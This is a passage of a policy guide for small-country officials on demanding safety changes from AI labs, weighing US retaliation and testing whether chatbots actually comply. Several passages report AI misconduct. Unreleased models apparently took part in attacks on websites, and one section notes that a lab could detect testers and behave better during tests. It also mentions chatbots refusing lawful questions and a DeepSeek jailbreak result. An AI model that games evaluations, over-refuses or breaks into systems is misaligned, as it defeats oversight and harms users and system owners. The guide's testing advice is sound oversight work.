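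An official can compare this risk with the benefit of the demand. Suppose the hypothetical country of five million sells the United States $2 billion of goods a year. An extra 10% tariff would come to $200 million a year, and if exporters absorbed half, they would lose $100 million. If ministers think an age check is worth $5 million a year, they should press for it only if that raises the chance of such a tariff by less than five percentage points. A letter that cites an existing privacy law probably raises the chance by far less than that, but fining an American company 5% of its global revenue might raise it by that much or more.

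A tariff would do little harm to a Caribbean or Pacific island that exports few goods. Losing visas, aid or its banks' access to dollars may hurt it much more.

China retaliated against Lithuania, a country of under three million people, after it let Taiwan open an office there under the name "Taiwanese" in 2021. China stopped clearing most Lithuanian goods through customs and pressed multinational companies to drop Lithuanian suppliers. Direct exports to China were only about 1% of Lithuania's total, so the pressure on suppliers was the greater worry. Lithuania kept the name, although its president soon called it a mistake, and the EU took China to the World Trade Organization on its behalf. A country that regulates DeepSeek, a Chinese company, should check its own exposure to China, both through direct exports and through multinational companies that buy from its suppliers.

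### Visas, testimony and lawsuits

Washington can also pressure individual officials. In May 2025 the State Department announced it would refuse visas to foreign nationals it held responsible for censoring Americans. The policy covers officials who demand that American platforms adopt "global content moderation policies", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans*.

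In December 2025 the department applied the policy to five people. The best-known was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. He had left office in 2024, so the ban could not change his decisions as a commissioner. Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025) reported that Paris and Berlin called the bans unacceptable intimidation. The five also included Imran Ahmed, the founder of a group that campaigns against online hate, who was already a lawful permanent resident of the United States (Jacobson, 2026).

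A federal judge suspended the policy in July 2026, finding that it probably discriminated against people who favour content moderation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump cannot use immigration law to silence technology researchers*, which takes the challengers' side. The ruling offers serving regulators limited reassurance, because the case concerned researchers and advocates, and the judge accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in keeping out foreign officials who censor speech inside the United States. An official is safer asking for a change that applies only to local users than for a worldwide one.

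Costa Rica, with about five million people, has faced similar pressure over 5G. In 2025, several of its legislators said the United States had cancelled their visas after they opposed a decree keeping Chinese suppliers out of the network.

Congress has mainly used letters. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, to give an interview about her attempt to have posts removed worldwide. She declined on 2 December. Jordan wrote again on 30 December, arguing that her American citizenship obliged her to cooperate and mentioning possible "additional steps". The eSafety Commissioner (2026) has released both letters. Inman Grant still refused when threatened with a contempt finding, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands*.

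The second letter draws on eSafety's correspondence with American platforms, which the committee had obtained. Jordan objected to a template eSafety had sent companies for publicly promising compliance, and to a question about how they would deal with VPNs. Officials writing to a lab should assume that a hostile legislator in Washington may make their letter public.

American companies have also sued foreign authorities in US courts. In February 2025 Rumble, a video site, and Trump's media company sued the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes in Florida over his orders to block accounts. The court found that they did not have to obey, because the judge had not delivered the orders through treaty channels. The message board 4chan sued Ofcom, the British regulator, in August 2025, but Ofcom still fined it £20,000 that October.

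Suits like these seldom put a foreign government's money at risk, because a federal statute protects foreign governments and their agencies from most cases in American courts. Legislators in Wyoming have proposed the GRANITE Act, which would let people sue foreign governments over censorship orders, but a state cannot remove that federal protection. State bills can still lead to national ones. New York passed a law against foreign libel judgments in 2008, and two years later Congress barred all American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. The second Jordan letter cites a House bill, the No Censors on our Shores Act, aimed at foreign officials themselves.

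### The Carolina Principles

Washington has also tried to persuade governments to regulate AI less. Before a G20 ministerial meeting in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). All the members then endorsed a non-binding text, which their leaders were due to consider in December (The Star, 2026, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*).

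The agreed text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), is milder than the request. It does not call on members to avoid new regulatory bodies, although The Star's article describes it that way. The ministers aim to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", write new rules only for gaps, and weigh the downsides of delaying useful technology. They also call on members to make their own policies and preserve national sovereignty. In the accompanying statement, the ministers describe their future frameworks as "informed by" the principles.

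Australia, a G20 member, announced its AI safety regulator ten weeks after the G20 ministers met. No small country belongs to the G20 in its own right, so if an American diplomat cites the ministers' principles to one, its officials can reply that it never agreed to them. They can also quote the principles to defend a request based on an existing privacy or consumer law and enforced by the agency that already applies that law, since the ministers recommended this approach.

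### Censorship and privacy

Critics at home will often call a safety demand censorship. Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap said this about Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill, and the eSafety Commissioner rejected the claim (Stan, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*, 2026). The American government also urged Australia to change its plans (The Queenslander, *‘Censorship’: US urges overhaul to social media laws*, 2026).

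The companies are right that a lab will refuse too much if it faces a large fine for one harmful answer and no penalty for refusing a lawful question. A chatbot that avoids every mention of suicide, for example, can't help a teenager who asks how to support a suicidal friend. Officials can meet much of this objection by requiring specific safeguards, such as a crisis number, without restricting which topics a chatbot may discuss. They can also test for excessive refusals and publish the results.

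The privacy objection to age checks is stronger, because it rests on actual breaches. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a supplier's systems and may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some users had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. South Korea once required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of a Korean portal and social network, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement, finding little evidence that it had reduced abusive posts.

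An age check can work without documents, as Apple's and Google's age-range tools do, although these tools give two large companies a further role in people's lives. The rule should forbid the lab and its suppliers from keeping any document after the check, and should include a method that needs no document.

Children will still get round some age checks. When Australia moved to raise penalties under its social media ban for under-16s, the EconoTimes commentary *The government is ‘doubling down’ on its social media ban* (2026) argued that bigger penalties were not enough. If a check stops few children, the loss of privacy for adults is hard to justify, so a ministry should set a date for reviewing each check.

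### Lost access and slower adoption

Local users and firms lose most if a lab withdraws, and company threats to withdraw, though often empty, make that loss easy to imagine. But users can also lose out when the lab complies with the demand. Suppose an age check puts off 5% of the hypothetical country's 1.5 million users. At the $3 a month per user assumed earlier, those users would lose $2.7 million a year, more than the lab spends on building the check. Some would be the children the check was meant to stop, but the rest would be adults who found it intrusive or tedious.

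People who worry about slower adoption add that a small country already gets new tools late and needs them more because it has fewer doctors, translators and programmers. An official can reply that most models reached Europe on time, but this is weaker evidence for a small country because Europe is a much larger market. A better response is to narrow the demand so that it doesn't restrict useful applications. For example, an age check on a consumer chatbot need not affect a hospital's translation software or a programmer's access to the same model.

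### The same powers in other hands

Jordan argued in his first letter to Inman Grant that a worldwide removal order by one government sets a precedent for others. Governments have already used safety and public-order powers against AI-generated criticism of their leaders. In July 2025, for example, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan.

Repressive governments can block chatbots without a small democracy's example, so the foreign precedent may matter less than critics fear. The risk at home is greater, because once a ministry can order a network operator to block a service within hours, every later minister has the same power, including one who dislikes a chatbot's answers about an election.

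A block on online services can quickly backfire on the government that orders it, as happened in Nepal, a country of about 30 million people. In late August 2025 the government gave social media companies seven days to register locally and name a contact person. Viber and TikTok had registered, but most large American platforms had not. On 4 September the government ordered operators to block 26 services, including Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and X.

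Young people were already angry about corruption and the wealth of politicians' children, and the block cut off the places where they discussed these things. It also cut families off from relatives working abroad, whose earnings make up at least a quarter of the economy. On 8 September police fired on protesters in Kathmandu, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night without having obtained the registrations. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, as protesters set fire to parliament. More than 70 people died in all. A former chief justice, Sushila Karki, led an interim government until elections in March 2026.

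The ban was not the only cause, and blocking one chatbot would probably never provoke anything like this. But the demand behind the ban, for a local contact, was mild and seemed the most sensible one for a small country to start with. Nepal's mistake was to enforce it by blocking nearly every service at once, a week after setting the deadline.

### Precautions

An official can take six precautions, most of them while the rule is still a draft.

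1. Name the conduct, not the company. A rule might cover any service that answers users' messages in conversation and has more than a set number of local users. Malaysia licenses social media and messaging services with at least eight million local users, a threshold that covered the Chinese services WeChat and TikTok as well as American ones. X said at first that it had fewer, so the law should also say who counts the users. A threshold that only American firms can meet may still count as discrimination under agreements like Malaysia's.

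2. Apply the same duties to domestic and Chinese firms, and enforce them. If the regulator's first three letters go to OpenAI, DeepSeek and a local bank that runs its own assistant, Washington will find it harder to call the rule an attack on American companies. South Korea's action against DeepSeek gives its regulator a similar defence.

3. Publish the reasons. A decision should identify the law and the evidence of harm, and explain why a milder step would not work. Publishing the correspondence too, with trade secrets removed, means that a hostile legislator can reveal little that the public has not already seen.

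4. Provide an appeal to a court that can suspend the order within days. X Corp's partial victories over eSafety are useful evidence that the Australian regulator does not have the last word. A country with few judges can use a shared court, as the islands served by the Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court do.

5. Keep blocks narrow and short. An order might cover one web address and lapse after 30 days unless a court renews it. The law should exclude private messaging altogether, and it should not allow a block merely because a company has failed to register. Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021, and a West African regional court later ruled that the suspension had violated freedom of expression.

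6. Consult allies before publishing the rule. The trade ministry can check existing agreements and read the annual report in which the American trade office lists foreign barriers, to see which digital rules it already complains about. A talk with the American embassy may show which wording would cause offence. Larger countries with similar rules can be asked in advance whether they would object publicly to any retaliation, as Paris and Berlin did over the visa bans. Jordan treated Inman Grant's presence at a private meeting with other regulators at Stanford as evidence of collusion, so it is safer to use ordinary diplomatic channels and to publish the agenda.

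## Checking whether the lab changed, and why

When a lab says it has met a demand, the official still has to find out whether the product behaves differently. The official should also judge whether the country's demand caused any change, since otherwise the ministry won't know which method is worth using again. Both tasks depend on what the ministry recorded before it sent its first letter.

### Testing before and after

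Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot to give the local crisis number whenever a user who says they are a teenager writes about suicide. It could test the result as follows:

1. Define a breach, here a conversation in which the chatbot never gives the number, and write the test conversations.
2. Before contacting the lab, run them from accounts inside the country. Save the full text, the date, the account's stated age, the language and the model version that the app displays.
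3. In the same week, run the same conversations from a country that has made no such demand. Staff at an embassy can do this on local phones. A VPN is a poor substitute, because the lab may also judge a user's location by phone number, payment card or app store.
4. After the lab's deadline, run both sets again from new accounts.
5. Repeat the test after the next model release. An instruction or filter written for one model may work badly with its successor, and the lab may simply forget a setting that it made for one small country.

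The ministry shouldn't send the lab all its test conversations as evidence. A lab that has seen them can fix the model's responses to those exact wordings without fixing the rest of the problem.

| Breaches inside the country | Breaches outside | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Stay the same | The lab made a local change |
| Fall | Fall | The lab made a worldwide change, for one of several possible reasons |
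| Stay the same | Fall | The lab changed the product for someone else and left this country out |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | The lab changed nothing, or too little for the test to detect |

In the third case, the official can ask for a feature that already exists.

Every new user should see the same age check at sign-up, so testing it takes only a few accounts on different phones, unless the lab is introducing it gradually. Testing a model's answers takes many more attempts because they vary from one conversation to the next.

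### What 59 clean conversations prove

If a chatbot breaches the rule in 5% of conversations, each conversation has a 95% chance of containing no breach. The chance of seeing no breach in 59 independent conversations is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. A tester who sees none in 59 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true breach rate is below 5%. With 58 conversations the chance is 5.1%, slightly too high to support that claim.

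For other sample sizes, the highest plausible breach rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean conversations. Getting this limit below 1% takes 299 clean conversations. One breach in 59 conversations raises the limit from 5% to about 8%, and a tester who wants to allow for one breach and stay below 5% needs 93 conversations. The tester should choose the number of conversations in advance, because continuing until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

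A rate below 5% may still be too high. If teenagers in the country have 10,000 conversations about suicide with the chatbot each year, a 4% breach rate means that the chatbot doesn't show the helpline number in 400 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, so 59 chats from one account may amount to one long test. Repeating the same wording causes a similar problem. If an official writes six questions and asks each about ten times, the official learns little about how the chatbot handles a seventh. In the worst case, where every repetition gives the same answer, the official has only six real tests, and six clean results are consistent with a breach rate of almost 40%.

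Tests can also mislead when testers don't write as real users do. Teenagers use slang, misspell words and approach a subject indirectly, often after an hour of talking about something else. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so short, tidy questions will probably make the product look safer than it is.

Finally, the company has to treat test accounts like any others. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and ran the engines more cleanly during them. A lab could similarly recognise a ministry's network, so testers should use ordinary phones and home connections.

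Test accounts can also make a company look worse than it is. In a follow-up to a 2025 trial that advised the Australian government, the testing firm KJR opened 50 social media accounts after Australia's ban for under-16s began, giving the user's age as 16. *Exclusive-Australia’s teen social media ban fails to clear first hurdle* (Kaye, 2026) reported that no platform asked for proof of age for any of the accounts. Meta objected that the accounts claimed to be above the minimum age and might not have behaved as real under-16s would. The objection has some merit, because platforms are supposed to look for signs of a child in how an account behaves, and a dummy account may show none.

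KJR's sample was also small for judging individual companies. No platform asked any of the 50 accounts for proof, which suggests that platforms overall ask such users less than 6% of the time. But KJR had only five or six accounts on each of the nine platforms, and a platform that asks more than a third of such users could still have asked none of six.

A failed test does not by itself prove that a platform broke the law. According to eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, the regulator has to prove that a platform did not take "reasonable steps" to keep children out, which it called a high standard. A small country can make its own cases easier to prove by writing a rule that a test alone can show was broken, such as "the chatbot must display this number".

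### The Reuters survey of 50 AI services

Reuters used simple methods to test far more AI products than most governments have. A week before Australia's age rules for AI services took effect on 9 March 2026, Reuters journalists reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. They asked each one for restricted content, asked about its moderation policies, read its terms of service and other published statements, and considered what companies told them.

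Nine products had introduced or announced age checks, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. Another 11 had filters for all users or planned to block Australians, either of which would also comply. The remaining 30 had taken no visible steps to comply. Most of the large assistants had started on age checks or filters, while three-quarters of the companion chatbots had neither in place nor planned. One-sixth of the companion chatbots did not publish an email address for reporting breaches, which the rules required.

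The survey measured how prepared companies were, because they still had a week before the deadline. Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi said they planned to comply but gave no details. The survey is mainly useful to a regulator as a baseline, because anyone can put the same prompts to the same 50 products after the deadline.

The official record since then is much narrower. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, a list that runs to 6 November 2026, contains two cases about age checks for AI-generated material, dated 19 May and 16 June. eSafety withheld the services' names, but they are probably the "nudify" services described earlier. The other 28 services did not necessarily comply, because such a list leaves out services that nobody has investigated.

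### Examining systems directly

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, argued in November 2026 that company policies and assurances can't show whether safeguards work. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she wants regulators to have the technical skill and legal power to examine for themselves how platforms and AI systems operate.

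eSafety's own inquiry into four companion chatbot companies supports the argument, because it relied largely on their answers. Character.AI reported 1,527 confirmed user reports of child sexual exploitation material worldwide in three months, while Chai reported eight. eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children found that only about five times as many had ever used Character.AI as Chai. The gap in reports may reflect how easy each company made it to complain, or how it counted complaints, and a regulator can't tell which from the totals.

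The answers also covered only July to September 2025. eSafety can require companies to report repeatedly, but these notices asked for only one report. Finding out whether Nomi added the age checks it promised would therefore take another notice or a test.

Asking questions also takes a regulator a lot of time. iTnews' *Transparency is uncomfortable for big tech companies* reported that Inman Grant once called the power to compel answers "a very labour-intensive process" and complained that Twitter had put its data out of small regulators' reach.

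The research provisions in Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill covered data access schemes and "sock puppet identities", or invented accounts, according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). A small country could start with a clause that lets approved researchers open false accounts even if a lab's terms of service forbid them, which would cost almost nothing. Inspecting the lab's own systems would require engineers of a kind few small states employ, and a lab with no local office could refuse to let them in.

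### Cheaper ways to check

A university can do most of the testing. The four sets of 59 conversations total 236. At ten minutes each, that is about 40 hours of work, which a class of 24 students could do in an afternoon. The students also speak the local language the way the chatbot's users do.

Civil society groups hear from parents and teachers about failures that nobody thought to test. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests an ombudsman to whom citizens can report harm from AI, and a cheaper first step in which officials collect incidents from public sources. It also mentions users donating their chat records to researchers, which avoids relying on unrealistic test accounts. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, and researchers must remove private details from their records.

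Surveys help show whether a change reached the people it was for. Researchers studying Australia's social media ban are combining surveys and interviews with phone data that young people volunteer, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews children's social media ban*. A ministry could add two questions to an existing school survey and ask them before and after it makes its demand.

A government can also ask the lab for figures. Stein and colleagues suggest some, such as the number of users, usage by region and what people use a model for. They warn that companies may consider these commercially sensitive, and that voluntary requests tend to bring the most information from companies already on good terms with the government. If a local firm runs an openly published model on its own computers, the developer may have no figures to give.

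Foreign institutes publish some test results that anyone can use. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A small country whose residents use DeepSeek could cite this result in a letter, while allowing for the US government's rivalry with China. Such results apply only to the version of the model tested, and mostly to English.

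### Working out what caused the change

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is weak by itself. Suppose an official thinks a letter has a 10% chance of making a lab add a feature within two months. The lab also adds such features for its own reasons about once every two years, so the chance of it doing so in any two months is about 8.3%. If the feature appears, the probability that the letter caused it is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.083), or about 57%.

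Pressure from other governments lowers the probability that the letter made the difference. If an EU deadline in the same two months means the lab had an 80% chance of acting without the letter, that probability falls to about 12%.

Whether the change is limited to the country is much better evidence of why the lab made it. Suppose the feature appears only in this country, as a response to the letter would, and only one in 20 of the changes the lab makes for its own reasons would be limited to one country like this. The probability that the letter caused the change then rises from 57% to about 96%.

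Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026, shortly before Australia's rules took effect, and eSafety probably caused that change. The company also removed open-ended chat for under-18s everywhere, but American lawsuits better explain that decision. Changes to the large assistants are harder to attribute, because the Australian deadline coincided with wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Character.AI.

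A company's stated reason helps most when it agrees with the other evidence. HammerAI, which runs another companion chatbot, told Reuters that it would initially block Australia to comply with the code, and the timing and location of the block also point to the code as the cause. In other cases, a lab may credit a minister because praise is easy to give, or deny that a demand had any effect to avoid encouraging more. An official can ask in writing when the lab decided on the change and which other countries received it, since a false answer to either question is easier to expose than a vague one.

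Internal documents would settle many of these questions, but governments rarely see them. The documents sometimes come out in American lawsuits or parliamentary inquiries, often years later, and a small ministry can search court filings for its country's name. Journalists and former employees may also know who asked for a feature.

Before sending the letter, the official should choose two or three countries that have not asked the lab for the change, preferably with similar languages, incomes and laws, and test the product there too as a comparison. If the change reaches those countries on the same day, the lab probably had its own reason for making it or was responding to someone larger.

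This comparison fails if the demand caused a worldwide change, because the countries that did nothing also benefit. When X limited Grok's image editing everywhere after several governments had objected, a comparison between countries could not have shown whose objection mattered. A worldwide change is therefore the most valuable result but also the hardest for a small country to claim credit for. The ministry would do better to tell parliament that its government was one of several that asked, which is accurate and leaves it on better terms with the others.

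### Conduct inside the lab

These tests show only how a released model answers, not how the lab trained it or what the lab does with models it hasn't released. Two labs' models could give identical answers even if only one lab had trained on private conversations or let an unfinished model run unsupervised on the open internet.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, write that the models involved in the attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States were not yet public. The companies' testing procedures had failed before any outsider had access. They also cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong. They want governments to oversee the development process itself. Realistically, only the country where a lab works, or a market as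 large as the EU, could do that.

A small country can see such conduct only when it involves the country's own systems. An agent that accesses a government website leaves a record in the server's logs, so the ministry should keep those logs for at least a year and compare them with any addresses the labs disclose. This works poorly without the lab's help. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI.

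For the rest, the official has to rely on documents. A lab can state in writing whether its agents have entered the country's systems and whether it trains on local users' conversations, and a named executive can sign the statement. Nobody in the country can verify the statement, but if a leak, a lawsuit or a larger regulator's inspection later contradicts it, the government may be able to act on the signed falsehood under consumer or contract law, even where no law covers the conduct itself.
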